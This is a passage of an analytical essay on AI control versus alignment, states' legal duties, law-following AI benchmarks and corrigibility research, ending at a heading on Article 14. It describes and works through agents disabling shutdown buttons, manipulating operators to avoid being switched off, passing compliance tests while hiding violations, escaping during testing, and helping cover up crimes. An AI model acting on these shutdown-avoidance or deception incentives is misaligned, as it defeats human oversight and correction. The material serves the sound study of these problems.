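But the article's explanation of the control problem starts with an alignment failure, in which a system's makers define its goal incorrectly and it develops aims that conflict with human values. People lose control only when the system outwits them. Later, also under control, the article describes an AI that harms humanity in blind pursuit of a goal that may have been benign. Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns the whole universe into paper clips is the same story, yet the article discusses it under alignment.

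One could defend this by saying that a bad goal gives a system a reason to escape and superior intelligence gives it the ability. Misalignment would then be one cause of losing control, as in the EU Code of Practice. But a system can resist control without a badly specified goal. The article itself cites Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to avoid shutdown. Even an agent with the right goal might avoid shutdown if it was not corrigible, like the one that put off obeying its manager. The article would have separated the two problems more clearly if it had started from this case.

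### Four outcomes and their order

Druzin and colleagues combine the two problems in a table of what might happen if AI becomes extremely powerful. This version adds the ranking from their text.

| | AI is aligned | AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| People can control it | Best: people flourish and stay in charge | Second worst: it sometimes does harm, but people can correct it |
| People cannot control it | Second best: people flourish but cannot overrule it | Worst: it does harm and nobody can stop it |

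In this ranking, alignment is a failsafe, since an aligned AI system would still serve people after they had lost control of it. The article calls this outcome only "arguably" better than keeping control of a misaligned system.

The article's own legal standard suggests the opposite order for the two middle outcomes. Precaution matters most when harm is irreversible, and Druzin and colleagues warn that humanity may have only one chance to get AI right. If people still control a misaligned system, they can look for the fault, retrain the system and perhaps reach the best outcome. If they have lost control of an aligned system, they cannot correct it when they change their minds about what they want. They would also struggle to know that it was aligned, because a deceptive system might behave just as well at first.

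Even if the article's ranking is right, it does not follow that governments should work on alignment first. Suppose that extinction is worth 0 and the best outcome 100, an aligned but uncontrolled AI system is worth 80, and a controlled but misaligned one is worth 60. A government can fund only one research programme, and the worst outcome follows if it fails. If alignment research has a 50 percent chance of success and control research 70 percent, the expected values are:

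alignment: 0.5 × 80 = 40

control: 0.7 × 60 = 42

As these invented numbers illustrate, control can be the better investment even when it leads to the less attractive result. Much of the case for AI control rests on similar reasoning, since safeguards may be achievable before anyone knows how to make a model trustworthy.

The best argument for the article's ranking is that control over a misaligned system may not last. The table assumes that people will notice and correct the system's bad behaviour every time. If the system is cleverer than its operators, a single lapse could lead to the worst outcome. This is partly why Soares and colleagues advised against relying on restrictions. Control would then mainly give people more time to work on alignment.

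The ranking also depends on who has control. Druzin and colleagues write about what "we" can control, but Chin and colleagues point out that control belongs to somebody in particular. The junta that spies on its population controls its AI system, and the system matches the junta's goals. Since the article's definition of alignment allows the goals to be those of policymakers, this should count as the best outcome. But the table describes that outcome as one in which AI promotes human flourishing, which this system does not. The junta's opponents would be better off with an uncontrolled AI system whose goal was human welfare, and they might even prefer a misaligned one that carried out the junta's orders badly.

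The duty that Druzin and colleagues propose would give states more power over AI. This is awkward for an argument based on human rights because, as they note, human rights law treats the state as the main oppressor. They point out that the ban on arbitrary killing also applies to a state's own AI systems, but the ban would not stop a junta from using AI for surveillance.

### Would the duty survive a different description of the risk?

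If the article had treated control and alignment as one problem, its legal conclusion would still stand. The Human Rights Committee asks whether a threat to life is reasonably foreseeable, so it would not need to know whether people might die because an AI system had the wrong goal or because nobody could stop it. The duty would also cover the threat from a terrorist who used an obedient system to design a pathogen.

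In the article's reasoning, human control matters only because it helps to keep people alive, so the argument would be weaker if the risk were described differently. People could lose control of a benevolent AI system without anyone dying, and the right to life would then offer them little protection. The same is true of gradual disempowerment, at least until people could no longer get food or medical care. The rights to self-determination and to take part in public affairs, which are in the same UN treaty, would fit these cases better.

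The technical premises matter more for deciding when states should act. The legal scholar John McGinnis wants to postpone regulation of existential risk until regulators know more, because he considers AI's benefits certain and the danger speculative. Critics of precaution often cite Cass Sunstein, who warned that the precautionary principle can paralyse governments by forbidding both action and inaction. But Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein accepts precaution against potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Their best reply to McGinnis is that people who lose control of AI might never regain it. Waiting would be much more reasonable if people could correct every mistake.

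The distinction also affects what states should do. An off switch, which Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, does nothing to improve a system's goals, yet a government might require one and consider its duty done. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work, but they suggest keeping AI products off the market until developers fully understand their potential harm. That comes close to a ban, since developers do not fully understand the models they sell now. A restriction on sales would also come too late to stop a model from escaping during testing, as OpenAI's agent did in the summer of 2026.

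The article understates what governments had already done. President Biden's executive order listed evasion of human control among the dangerous abilities of AI models, but the article describes the order as limited to issues such as fraud, disinformation and cybersecurity. The article also states that the AI Act does not address the risk of a system escaping human control, although recital 110 of the Act mentions issues of control. European governments could therefore argue that they have at least begun to do what the duty requires.

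### Doubts about precaution as binding law

The weakest step in the legal argument is the claim that the precautionary principle binds every state on AI. Druzin and colleagues record much of the contrary evidence in their footnotes. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that, in general international law, the principle applied only to the environment. In a 2010 ruling on pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof.

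The International Court of Justice discussed precaution again in July 2025, in an advisory opinion on climate change. It listed precaution as a guiding principle for interpreting and applying other rules, separately from the duties to prevent significant environmental harm and to cooperate. But it also held that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". Druzin and colleagues could therefore argue more safely that precaution is part of the care a state must take under an existing duty, such as protecting life. They would not then need to prove that precaution binds states by itself. They would still need better evidence than a non-zero risk, such as expert warnings or real escapes, because almost any new technology has some tiny chance of causing a catastrophe.

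Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, finds that states' duty to regulate private actors is a "golden thread" in the opinion. This helps the argument about AI because private companies build most advanced systems. The opinion is not binding, but Foster notes that such opinions often clarify binding law.

Even for climate change, it is hard to tell whether a state has done enough. Mayer argues in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation* (2026) that the court gave little guidance on this. He suggests that judges could look at indicators such as whether a state's policies match its own targets and whether it carries out its treaty obligations. AI has no equivalent of the Paris Agreement, so judges would have fewer indicators. They might ask whether a government enforces its own AI laws.

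The human rights cases are also weaker support than the article suggests. To show that a threat can be distant, it cites a complaint by Torres Strait islanders about Australia's response to climate change, in which the Human Rights Committee considered dangers 10 to 15 years away. But the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders, and a government could argue that it still has time to protect people from superintelligence. In another case, methane exploded at a Turkish rubbish tip and killed people living nearby. Experts had warned the authorities about that danger two years earlier, whereas nobody can describe in such detail how AI might cause human extinction.

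### What law can still do after control is lost

*From Slaves to Synths* (2026), an article about superintelligence and legal personality, uses the same vocabulary but is less optimistic about law. It calls control and alignment the "two primary families of risk". It defines the control problem as whether people could contain or deactivate a system more capable than they are, and discusses the system's goals under alignment, so the two terms don't overlap as they do in Druzin and colleagues' account. It then argues that licensing, liability and sanctions depend on the state's ability to compel obedience, which a superintelligence might evade.

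Druzin and colleagues, by contrast, call law "our last line of defense". The two positions are compatible if the law applies to developers before a superintelligence exists. A state can refuse a company a licence or prosecute its directors, but neither measure would do much against a superintelligence that had already escaped. If *From Slaves to Synths* is right about the limits of enforcement, governments have more reason to act early.

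Sayapin (2026), in *International Law for a Fragile World*, also compares technological risk with environmental damage, because both can cross borders, accumulate and become irreversible. He adds that autonomy makes technological risk different, and that AI changes the conditions under which people can exercise control and lawyers can attribute responsibility. International lawyers have long paired control with responsibility, but Druzin and colleagues pair it with alignment.

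The duty would matter most in the United States and China, which are among the hardest countries to bring before a human rights body. The United States has ratified the Covenant but has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. China has signed the Covenant without ratifying it. The European Court of Human Rights could hear a case against Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, but not against the United States or China. Druzin and colleagues respond that the right to life is also customary law, which binds states regardless of treaties, and that governments care about their reputations.

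In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for "cast-iron guarantees" on the safety of AI. Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) reports that he wanted the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines. He also asked for independent verification and said he would write to AI companies to urge them to reduce the risks within their control.

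## Alignment as obedience to law

Druzin and colleagues want governments to regulate AI companies. Other legal scholars want AI systems themselves to obey the law, and call this a form of alignment. This changes the target of alignment from what people want from a system to what statutes and court rulings require of it, or at least to how a good lawyer would interpret its instructions.

### Filling the gaps in an instruction

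In 2018 the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared a badly specified reward to an incomplete contract. A reward is the score that an AI system learns to maximise. In their example, taken from earlier work on AI safety, a robot earns its reward by carrying boxes across a room. When somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward depends only on the boxes.

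A human worker's contract probably doesn't mention vases either. Employers can't foresee everything, and writing down everything they can foresee would cost too much. But the worker walks around the vase because she knows that her employer would be angry and that a court would not accept "my contract only mentioned boxes" as an excuse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that incomplete contracts can still work because law and social norms fill the gaps. Even careful engineers will write incomplete rewards, so AI systems need a way to fill the gaps too.

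Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, proposed aligning AI systems by having them learn from law. Engineers can tell a system how good or bad an action is for only a small sample of actions and situations, and the system has to generalise from that sample. Nay thought that law could supply much of what the sample leaves out. Contracts and flexible standards such as "reasonable care" show how people communicate goals that they cannot spell out in full, so they could help a system understand its user. From public law, such as criminal statutes, the system could learn what it owes to everybody else.

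Nay treated public law as a record of values that a democracy has endorsed. He admitted that it also reflects who had political power at the time, but he preferred it to surveys, to people labelling situations as ethical or unethical, and to the beliefs of AI developers, because none of these offers an authoritative way to combine people's preferences. He focused on American law. One could check whether a system understood the law by comparing its answers with court rulings or, where there were none, with the opinions of legal experts. That would not show whether the system obeys the law, since a tax evader may understand tax law extremely well.

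### Henchmen and law-following agents

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents. It distinguishes three kinds of alignment. An intent-aligned agent does what its principal, the person it works for, intends. A value-aligned agent also follows ethical rules, usually ones its developer chose. A law-aligned agent serves its principal but refuses to break the law.

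They call a loyal agent without such limits an "AI henchman". It breaks the law whenever this helps its principal and the risk seems worth taking. It may still obey the law most of the time, as a drug smuggler might keep to the speed limit. The word "aligned" alone does not distinguish a henchman from a law-abiding agent, so the three labels make the term clearer.

O'Keefe and colleagues think there may be a market for henchmen. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that this prediction has not come true.

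O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about the use of AI henchmen in government. A would-be tyrant needs many officials to cooperate, and human officials can refuse illegal orders. AI henchmen would remove that obstacle by carrying out such orders. The threat of a lawsuit would do little to replace it, because legal immunities often protect the state and its employees.

O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal concerns American law and gives priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence. They are unsure which other laws an AI agent should follow, and how strictly. Agents would have legal duties but would not need rights. Before using an agent in government or another high-stakes setting, a person would have to demonstrate that it follows the law. Elsewhere, courts could hold people liable after their agents caused harm.

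### Judges and employees as models

Nicholas Caputo, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), focuses more on how judges reason than on what the law requires. A judge extends rules and past decisions to a new case, much as an AI model extends patterns in its training data to a new request. Several answers may fit the rules and past decisions equally well. One of Caputo's examples is the English case *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, which the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed at length. A mother was at home when her family had a car crash. She saw them in hospital about two hours later and sued over the shock. Earlier courts had mostly compensated people who were at the scene, and it was unclear whether seeing the family in hospital was close enough to the accident to qualify.

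Dworkin thinks a judge should look for the principle that best justifies the earlier decisions. Caputo compares this with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks judges can reason by analogy with past cases without agreeing on a deeper theory. Caputo compares this with a method in which a model consults a set of decided examples. He draws on legal systems like the American one, in which past rulings bind later courts, but he borrows their methods more than their rules. A test of such a model would have to examine its reasoning as well as its answer. Kolt and colleagues suggest studying the reasoning that models write down, but warn that it is often an unreliable explanation.

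Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, complains that other scholars treat law as an umpire that penalises misbehaving AI systems, when it could also be a coach. In his example, a user asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for 30 May 2027. That is the day of the Indianapolis 500, and the best room left costs $1,000. ChatGPT could book it or look for a cheaper one in Indianapolis. Boeglin divides the alignment problem into four parts and finds legal tools for each:

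- **Control** requires the agent to have the user's authority before it books anything.
- **Orientation** tells it whom to serve. It may not choose a worse hotel because OpenAI would earn a larger commission.
- **Divination** means working out what the user wants from the instruction, past bookings and ordinary commercial practice.
- **Ethics** forbids it to get a discount by blackmailing the hotelier, even if the user wouldn't mind.

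Boeglin gives "control" yet another meaning. He considers an AI system under control when it has internalised human objectives and values and has enough autonomy to pursue them. Most AI researchers would call that alignment, and such a system might still resist being switched off.

Many of Boeglin's tools come from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, such as employees and brokers. Such an agent must stay within the authority her principal has given her, and must sometimes ask what an instruction means. Agency law also limits when she may pass the work on to someone else, a question that arises whenever one AI agent delegates to another. Some agents and advisers also owe a fiduciary duty of loyalty, so they must put the other person's interests before their own. An AI shopping assistant with this duty could not steer its user towards products whose sellers paid its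 developer.

The comparison with human agents is weaker on enforcement. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) recounts O'Keefe and colleagues' point that agency law developed on the assumption that agents must obey the law whatever their principals want. A broker who helps a client commit fraud can go to prison herself. An AI agent currently has no legal duty of its own to obey the law, no licence to lose and no savings to pay damages.

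Kolt and colleagues combine these approaches as "legal alignment". O'Keefe, Caputo and Boeglin are co-authors, so the survey is not independent support for the earlier proposals. Under legal alignment, a system could follow the content of law, use legal methods to interpret its instructions, or operate within legal structures such as agency and fiduciary duty. The survey does not choose one country's law. Developers or regulators would have to decide which jurisdiction and areas of law apply, and how certain compliance must be.

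Their survey covers testing in the most detail. Researchers would run agents through realistic tasks, compare them with people doing the same work, try to provoke violations and study what agents do after release. Governments could require tests by outsiders and reports of real violations, and certify systems for risky fields such as medicine.

### An eviction and a raffle

Suppose the owner of a small apartment building has an AI agent that handles her letters and accounts. She tells it to give notice to an 84-year-old tenant who has lived there for nineteen years and has nowhere to go. Her state lets landlords end a month-to-month tenancy on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. Later, she tells the agent to sell the other tenants $2 raffle tickets to pay for a bench in the courtyard. The state requires a permit for every raffle, but she doesn't have one, and getting it would take six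 weeks.

The first order may do great harm even though it is lawful. The second is unlawful, but everybody wants the bench and nobody will lose more than a few dollars.

| Target of alignment | Notice to the tenant | Raffle without a permit |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's intent | Sends it | Runs it |
| The developer's values | May object or refuse | Probably runs it |
| Every applicable law | Sends it | Refuses |
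| Core laws only, as O'Keefe and colleagues might accept | Sends it | Probably runs it |
| Law as a minimum, as Kolt and colleagues propose | May refuse on other grounds | Refuses or applies for the permit |

An agent that follows only core laws behaves like a henchman in both cases. Unlike a henchman, it would refuse if the owner asked it to forge the tenant's signature on an agreement to leave. This is a reasonable result for O'Keefe and colleagues, who are worried about tyranny and extortion, but it makes "law-following AI" a slightly misleading name, since the agent follows only some laws.

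Legal reasoning could also help the agent find a better way to carry out the orders. An agent on Boeglin's model would try to find out what the owner wants. If she needs 4B empty to replace the pipes, the agent could suggest moving the tenant to a vacant flat downstairs. An agent on Caputo's model might ask why the state requires permits. If the purpose is to stop swindlers, the bench raffle hardly conflicts with it, though few judges would ignore the requirement for that reason. An agent that learned its values from law, as Nay proposed, might take the 30-day rule as evidence that society accepts such evictions, though the rule might also reflect successful lobbying by landlords.

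### What agents do when they can break the law

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested AI agents on a law that was easy to obey. Each agent had to choose a picture for a website, a piece of merchandise or an investor presentation from a collection of 200 photographs. Half were public-domain pictures from the US National Park Service, and half were copyrighted pictures from a commercial library. The researchers paired photographs that looked alike, so an agent could reliably tell which were copyrighted only by opening the file that held the copyright notice. A suitable lawful picture was always available.

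Hui and colleagues tested 11 models released between May 2024 and December 2025, running each combination of task, wording and setting 240 times. They also gave equivalent tasks to 176 people. The wording was neutral, included a reminder to respect copyright, added time pressure, or combined time pressure with an instruction not to worry about licences. The table shows how often some of the models chose a copyrighted picture for the website.

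| | Neutral | Reminded | Hurried | Told not to worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.3% | 10.8% | 40.0% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% | 25.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.6% | 24.2% | 53.3% | 64.6% |
| People | 35.7% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% |

Half the pictures were under copyright, so an agent choosing at random would break the law about half the time, and Llama 4 Scout did no better under the neutral wording. Hui and colleagues examined 100 violations by three of the models and found that in about 45 the agent had never opened the copyright file. In about 25 it had seen the notice and used the picture anyway, sometimes because it assumed the user had already paid. Most of the violations therefore looked more like carelessness than the work of a henchman, since the agent knowingly put the user's wishes above the law in only about 10.

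Telling the agents not to worry about licences had opposite effects on proprietary and open-weight models. All seven proprietary models broke the law less often than under the neutral wording, perhaps because the mention of licences reminded them to check. The four open-weight models, which anyone can download, broke it more often. Hui and colleagues suggest that these models put the user's instruction first. That can't be the whole explanation for Llama 4 Scout, which chose copyrighted pictures more often than chance would predict, although the user had only allowed them, not asked for them.

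In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of law, including data protection, discrimination and consumer protection. They wrote 60 innocent-sounding requests that an agent could carry out lawfully or unlawfully, and expanded them to 600 variations. Seven models tried each variation ten times. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55.3 percent of cases and the worst, Qwen3 14B, in 38.1 percent. Giving Gemini the text of the relevant EU rules made almost no difference.

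These figures are rough. Lichkovski and colleagues checked only the agent's first response and discarded attempts in which it did not use the necessary tool, leaving only about 30 percent of attempts in the worst category. Companies have also released much stronger models since both experiments, so the percentages may not describe current agents.

Agents may treat serious crimes differently from copyright infringement. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested agents in a scenario where a chief executive told them to help cover up crimes for the company's profit. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused in all ten runs. GLM 4.7, a Chinese model, complied in all ten, and Grok 4 complied in five. Ten runs of one scenario is a small sample, but GPT-5.2, which refused every time, still chose a copyrighted picture in about 40 percent of neutral tasks. A model's refusal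 to help with an obvious crime is therefore poor evidence that it will follow more mundane laws.

The wording of a rule also affects whether AI agents follow it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports that most models always complied with a rule phrased as a strict requirement when they had no other incentives. Adding information about the penalty substantially reduced compliance in every model tested. One possible explanation is that a stated penalty makes breaking the rule look permissible for anyone willing to accept the penalty. Pressure from colleagues could also make compliant agents break a rule, or make disobedient ones comply.

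### A standard that the public can change

The best argument for legal alignment is that people outside AI companies can read the law, challenge it in court and vote to change it. If an agent obeys a bad eviction law, the tenant's supporters can at least campaign to change the law. By contrast, nobody elected the people who chose the sources for Anthropic's first published constitution for Claude, which included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. O'Keefe and colleagues also cite Google's attempt in 2024 to make its image generator show a more diverse range of people, which led it to depict German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. Critics saw this as a company imposing its politics on users.

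However, the law permits much that is cruel or harmful, as the example of the tenant in 4B shows. Kolt and colleagues agree, and answer that law should be a lower bound to which developers can add other values. This is sensible, but it limits the gain in legitimacy, because whether the agent sends the eviction notice still depends on values that a company chose.

Law can also be too strict. Legislators often write rules expecting officials to enforce them only some of the time. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never exceeds the speed limit, even in a medical emergency. They also value civil disobedience, and worry about a society whose AI systems never resist a law. O'Keefe and colleagues would let an agent take some legal risks, which would help in such cases but would make its compliance harder to test.

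**Unjust laws** are a more serious problem. Kolt and colleagues answer that a well-aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, and they suggest international human rights law as a possible standard for other cases. They admit that letting systems choose which laws to obey could erode the rule of law. In an interview with The Regulatory Review, *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Alignment*, Boeglin says that developers might reasonably decline to align their systems with the laws of countries whose values they reject. Both replies seem right, but they give developers back some of the power that legal alignment takes from them. The claim that law has more legitimacy than a company's values also depends on how a country makes its laws, and O'Keefe and colleagues make that claim only for a republic.

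Obeying the law is also harder when an agent acts across borders. For example, someone in Norway might buy a raffle ticket from an agent that runs on a server in Ireland. Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law might apply, including those of the server, the developer, the user and anyone the agent affects. They suggest giving agents location data and up-to-date databases of national law, and testing whether they choose the correct jurisdiction. Boeglin considers the variation in law between countries an advantage, because many other methods of alignment would apply the same values everywhere. Following local law works well when everyone involved is in one country, but in the raffle example someone still has to decide whose values prevail.

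Many legal rules also depend on what a person intended or knew. If the owner's agent tells a buyer that a thirty-year-old roof is new, this may be fraud or an innocent mistake, depending on whether the agent knew the truth. Kolt and colleagues accept that concepts like intent and knowledge do not transfer easily to AI and that legislators may have to amend the law. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed in 2024 that courts should judge AI systems by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done. A court could then decide the case without looking inside the model. Developers who want to prevent deliberate deception would still need to know whether the agent had lied or made a mistake, because the two faults need different fixes.

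Legal alignment could also become circular. AI systems already help people draft and interpret legal texts. If AI systems came to shape the laws that are supposed to restrain them, those laws would no longer be an independent check. Kolt and colleagues suggest leaving consequential legal decisions to humans.

So far, the idea has influenced scholarship more than policy. More than forty scholars met to discuss it in August 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). Kolt and colleagues find some support for the idea in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which refer to conduct by an AI model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. The EU Code of Practice uses a similar comparison in its definition of "lawlessness". O'Keefe posted early versions of his proposal online in 2022 and may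 have influenced these texts, but nothing in them shows a connection. Kolt and colleagues note that the most prominent American and European rules do not require developers to test for legal alignment.

### Does law solve the technical problem?

Legal alignment mainly concerns what an AI system should do, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that developers must still find a way to make the system do it. They imagine a user who sincerely wants her agent to obey the law. A reliably intent-aligned agent would obey, but nobody knows how to guarantee intent-alignment, so the agent may break the law against her wishes. Developers would face the same difficulty if they tried to align the agent with a statute instead of her wishes.

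Law can still help with part of the technical work. Courts have spent centuries applying vague phrases to particular facts, and their decisions give developers far more examples than a typical list of company principles does. In a 2025 study that Kolt and colleagues discuss, He and colleagues used rules of legal interpretation and methods from administrative rulemaking to address ambiguity in the principles that guide AI models. Clearer instructions should prevent some failures. In the copyright experiment, a simple reminder prevented most of Claude Opus 4.5's violations on the website task.

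The remaining violations are harder to explain by a lack of clarity, since the agent had the instruction and could read the copyright notice. Gemini's result in the EU test also suggests that access to the relevant rules is not enough. Nay was right that law contains much information about what people want, but a system must also act on that information.

Boeglin's account of control has a similar problem. He counts penalties among the legal tools that could keep an AI agent on task. People respond to penalties because they want to keep their money and freedom. For an AI model, the closest equivalent is a lower score during training, and developers already use such scores with mixed results. The experiment in which threats of punishment reduced compliance is another reason to doubt that methods for disciplining people will work unchanged on machines.

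An agent might also obey only when it expects somebody to check. Kolt and colleagues use the term "deceptive legal alignment" for systems that do well on compliance tests while breaking the law in ways hard to detect. They recommend supplementing standard tests with attempts to provoke violations that those tests would miss. They also hope that AI systems might adopt the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's "internal point of view", accepting the law as a standard for their own conduct instead of merely avoiding punishment. Hart's idea describes the result developers want, but not how to train a system to have it.

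O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to test agents before using them, partly because a sophisticated agent may later hide its violations from the courts. But it might also hide violations from the testers.

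## Corrigibility and the legal duty to provide an off switch

If an AI agent can hide its lawbreaking from its testers, people will at least want to be able to switch it off. In a 1951 radio talk quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), Alan Turing considered keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The EU has since written a stop button into law for some AI systems, and diplomats in Geneva have drafted a similar provision for weapons. Researchers who study corrigibility think a button is not enough, because a capable agent may have reason to prevent people from pressing it.

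### Why an agent might disable its off switch

Suppose finishing a task is worth 1 to an AI agent and being off is worth 0. The agent expects its operator to press the off button with probability 0.3. It can disable the button first, which costs it 0.05 in time and effort. The expected values are:

leave the button alone: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70

disable the button: 1 − 0.05 = 0.95

An agent that maximises expected value will disable its shutdown button if doing so loses less than 0.30 in value, the amount it expects to lose to a shutdown. Stuart Russell explained the reason with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", meaning that an agent can't achieve its goal once it has been shut down.

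Guarding the button better makes it harder to disable, but the agent may have other options. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person sitting in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of defection. The system would then need to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, and the person may be the easiest. If the agent convinces its operator that all is well, the probability of a shutdown might fall from 0.3 to 0.01 even though the button still works.

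Ordinary software has no such options, so programmers can easily make it stop on command. But some recent AI models have interfered with shutdown in experiments.

### Paying the agent to accept shutdown

Armstrong proposed making the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, and Soares and colleagues analysed a version of this idea. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives a compensating payment. No money changes hands, since the payment is just a number added to the score that the agent maximises. It equals the value the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button, minus the value it expects from being shut down:

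payment = E(task value, if not pressed) − E(shutdown value, if pressed)

In the example, the payment is 1 − 0 = 1. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.00, while disabling it is still worth 0.95. The agent would lose 0.05 by preventing a shutdown that no longer leaves it worse off.

The payment has to be about the right size. The table adds a third option, in which the agent spends 0.05 to make sure somebody presses the button.

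| Payment | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | **0.95** | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | **0.95** | 0.45 |
| 1 | **1.00** | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 1.15 | 0.95 | **1.45** |

An agent rewarded too highly for being shut down would try to get itself shut down. If it couldn't reach the button, it might do something harmful to frighten its operator into pressing it. Some philosophers nevertheless propose giving AI systems the goal of being shut down. Goldstein argues in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) that such a system would act as a tripwire, because if it learned how to escape human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming people. Goldstein considers the risk of manipulation less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

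If the agent loses 0.05 by interfering with the button, any compensation between about 0.83 and 1.07 keeps it from interfering. If it loses only 0.005, the range shrinks to between about 0.98 and 1.01. The compensation therefore has to be more exact for a more capable agent, which probably loses less by interfering. It also has to change over time, because an agent that wins a lottery, for example, can do more for its goal by staying on, and the earlier compensation may then be too small. The formula therefore recalculates the compensation for each action the agent considers.

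Soares and colleagues proved that, in their simple model, an agent with this payment shuts down when somebody presses the button and would not give up any task value just to make a press more or less likely. The payment fixes the original calculation, but they found the agent could still be dangerous.

One remaining problem concerns the machines that the agent builds or programs. Suppose it is writing software for cranes on a building site. Making the cranes respond to the off button would take an extra afternoon and reduce the agent's payoff by 0.01. If the agent does this work, it expects 0.99 whether or not anyone presses the button. If it skips the work, it expects 1.00 either way, because the payment also makes up for anything that goes wrong in the shutdown. So it skips the work, and when someone presses the button, the agent stops but the cranes keep moving. A heavier penalty for this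 would not help, since the payment would rise to cancel it.

The compensating reward also creates a strange incentive to gamble. In another example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But the agent could also build a mechanical arm that presses the off button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value "if not pressed" is 10. Since the reward for being shut down matches that value, the agent gets 10 after tails as well. By arranging to be shut down after tails, it doubles its expected score without changing the coin's odds.

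By the same logic, the agent would gain by removing anything that caused a shutdown after good news. In a serious case, it could manipulate programmers who planned to switch it off once it achieved its goal. Soares and colleagues thought that calculating the agent's expectations differently might fix the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the cranes, because the compensation that makes the agent accept shutdown also makes it indifferent to what happens afterwards.

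They did not expect anyone to build this button into a real agent. They used it as a small test case for the larger problem of correction, and reported that even this case remained unsolved.

### An agent that is unsure what people want

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a different approach, modelling an agent that aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The agent therefore treats an attempt to switch it off as information about what is best. In their game, the agent moves first and can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and give the person a chance to switch it off.

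Suppose a gardening robot is deciding whether to cut down an old pear tree. It estimates a 60 percent chance that the owner wants more light, which would make felling the tree worth 10 to her, and a 40 percent chance that she loves the tree, which would make felling it worth −10. If she knows what she wants, she will stop the robot only in the second case.

cut at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

switch itself off: 0

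announce the plan and wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by waiting. Even if it is 99 percent sure that she wants the tree gone, waiting is worth 9.9 and cutting at once is worth 9.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot like this never gains by disabling its off switch, provided that the person always chooses what is best for her. If the robot also has any real doubt about her wishes, waiting is strictly better.

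People are not that reliable, so suppose the owner is often distracted and gives the wrong answer one time in five. For the robot that is 60 percent sure, waiting is now worth 4, which is still better than cutting at once. For the robot that is 99 percent sure, waiting is worth only 7.9, so it cuts down the tree without asking. When a right decision gains as much as a wrong one loses, as here, the robot waits only if the owner is less likely to be mistaken than the robot is.

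People would sometimes want a machine that its user can't switch off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the child should not have an off switch. But a superhuman system might judge every adult to be as unfit to use the switch as the toddler. Even if that judgment were usually right, the system could still have the wrong goal, and people would then need to stop it.

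A robot made as uncertain as possible would be of little use, so designers can't solve this problem that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn about the person's wishes only from what she does with the switch. If it could also read her letters, it might have reason to disable the switch, read them and then decide about the tree by itself. Uncertainty also doesn't help if the goal itself is wrong, as with Soares and colleagues' system that goes on drugging people.

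In this game, the robot accepts shutdown because it relies on the owner's judgment. A legal power to stop a machine does not usually depend on whether the person using it has judged correctly. If a factory worker hits the emergency stop because she has misread a dial, the machine should still stop.

### The stop button in Article 14

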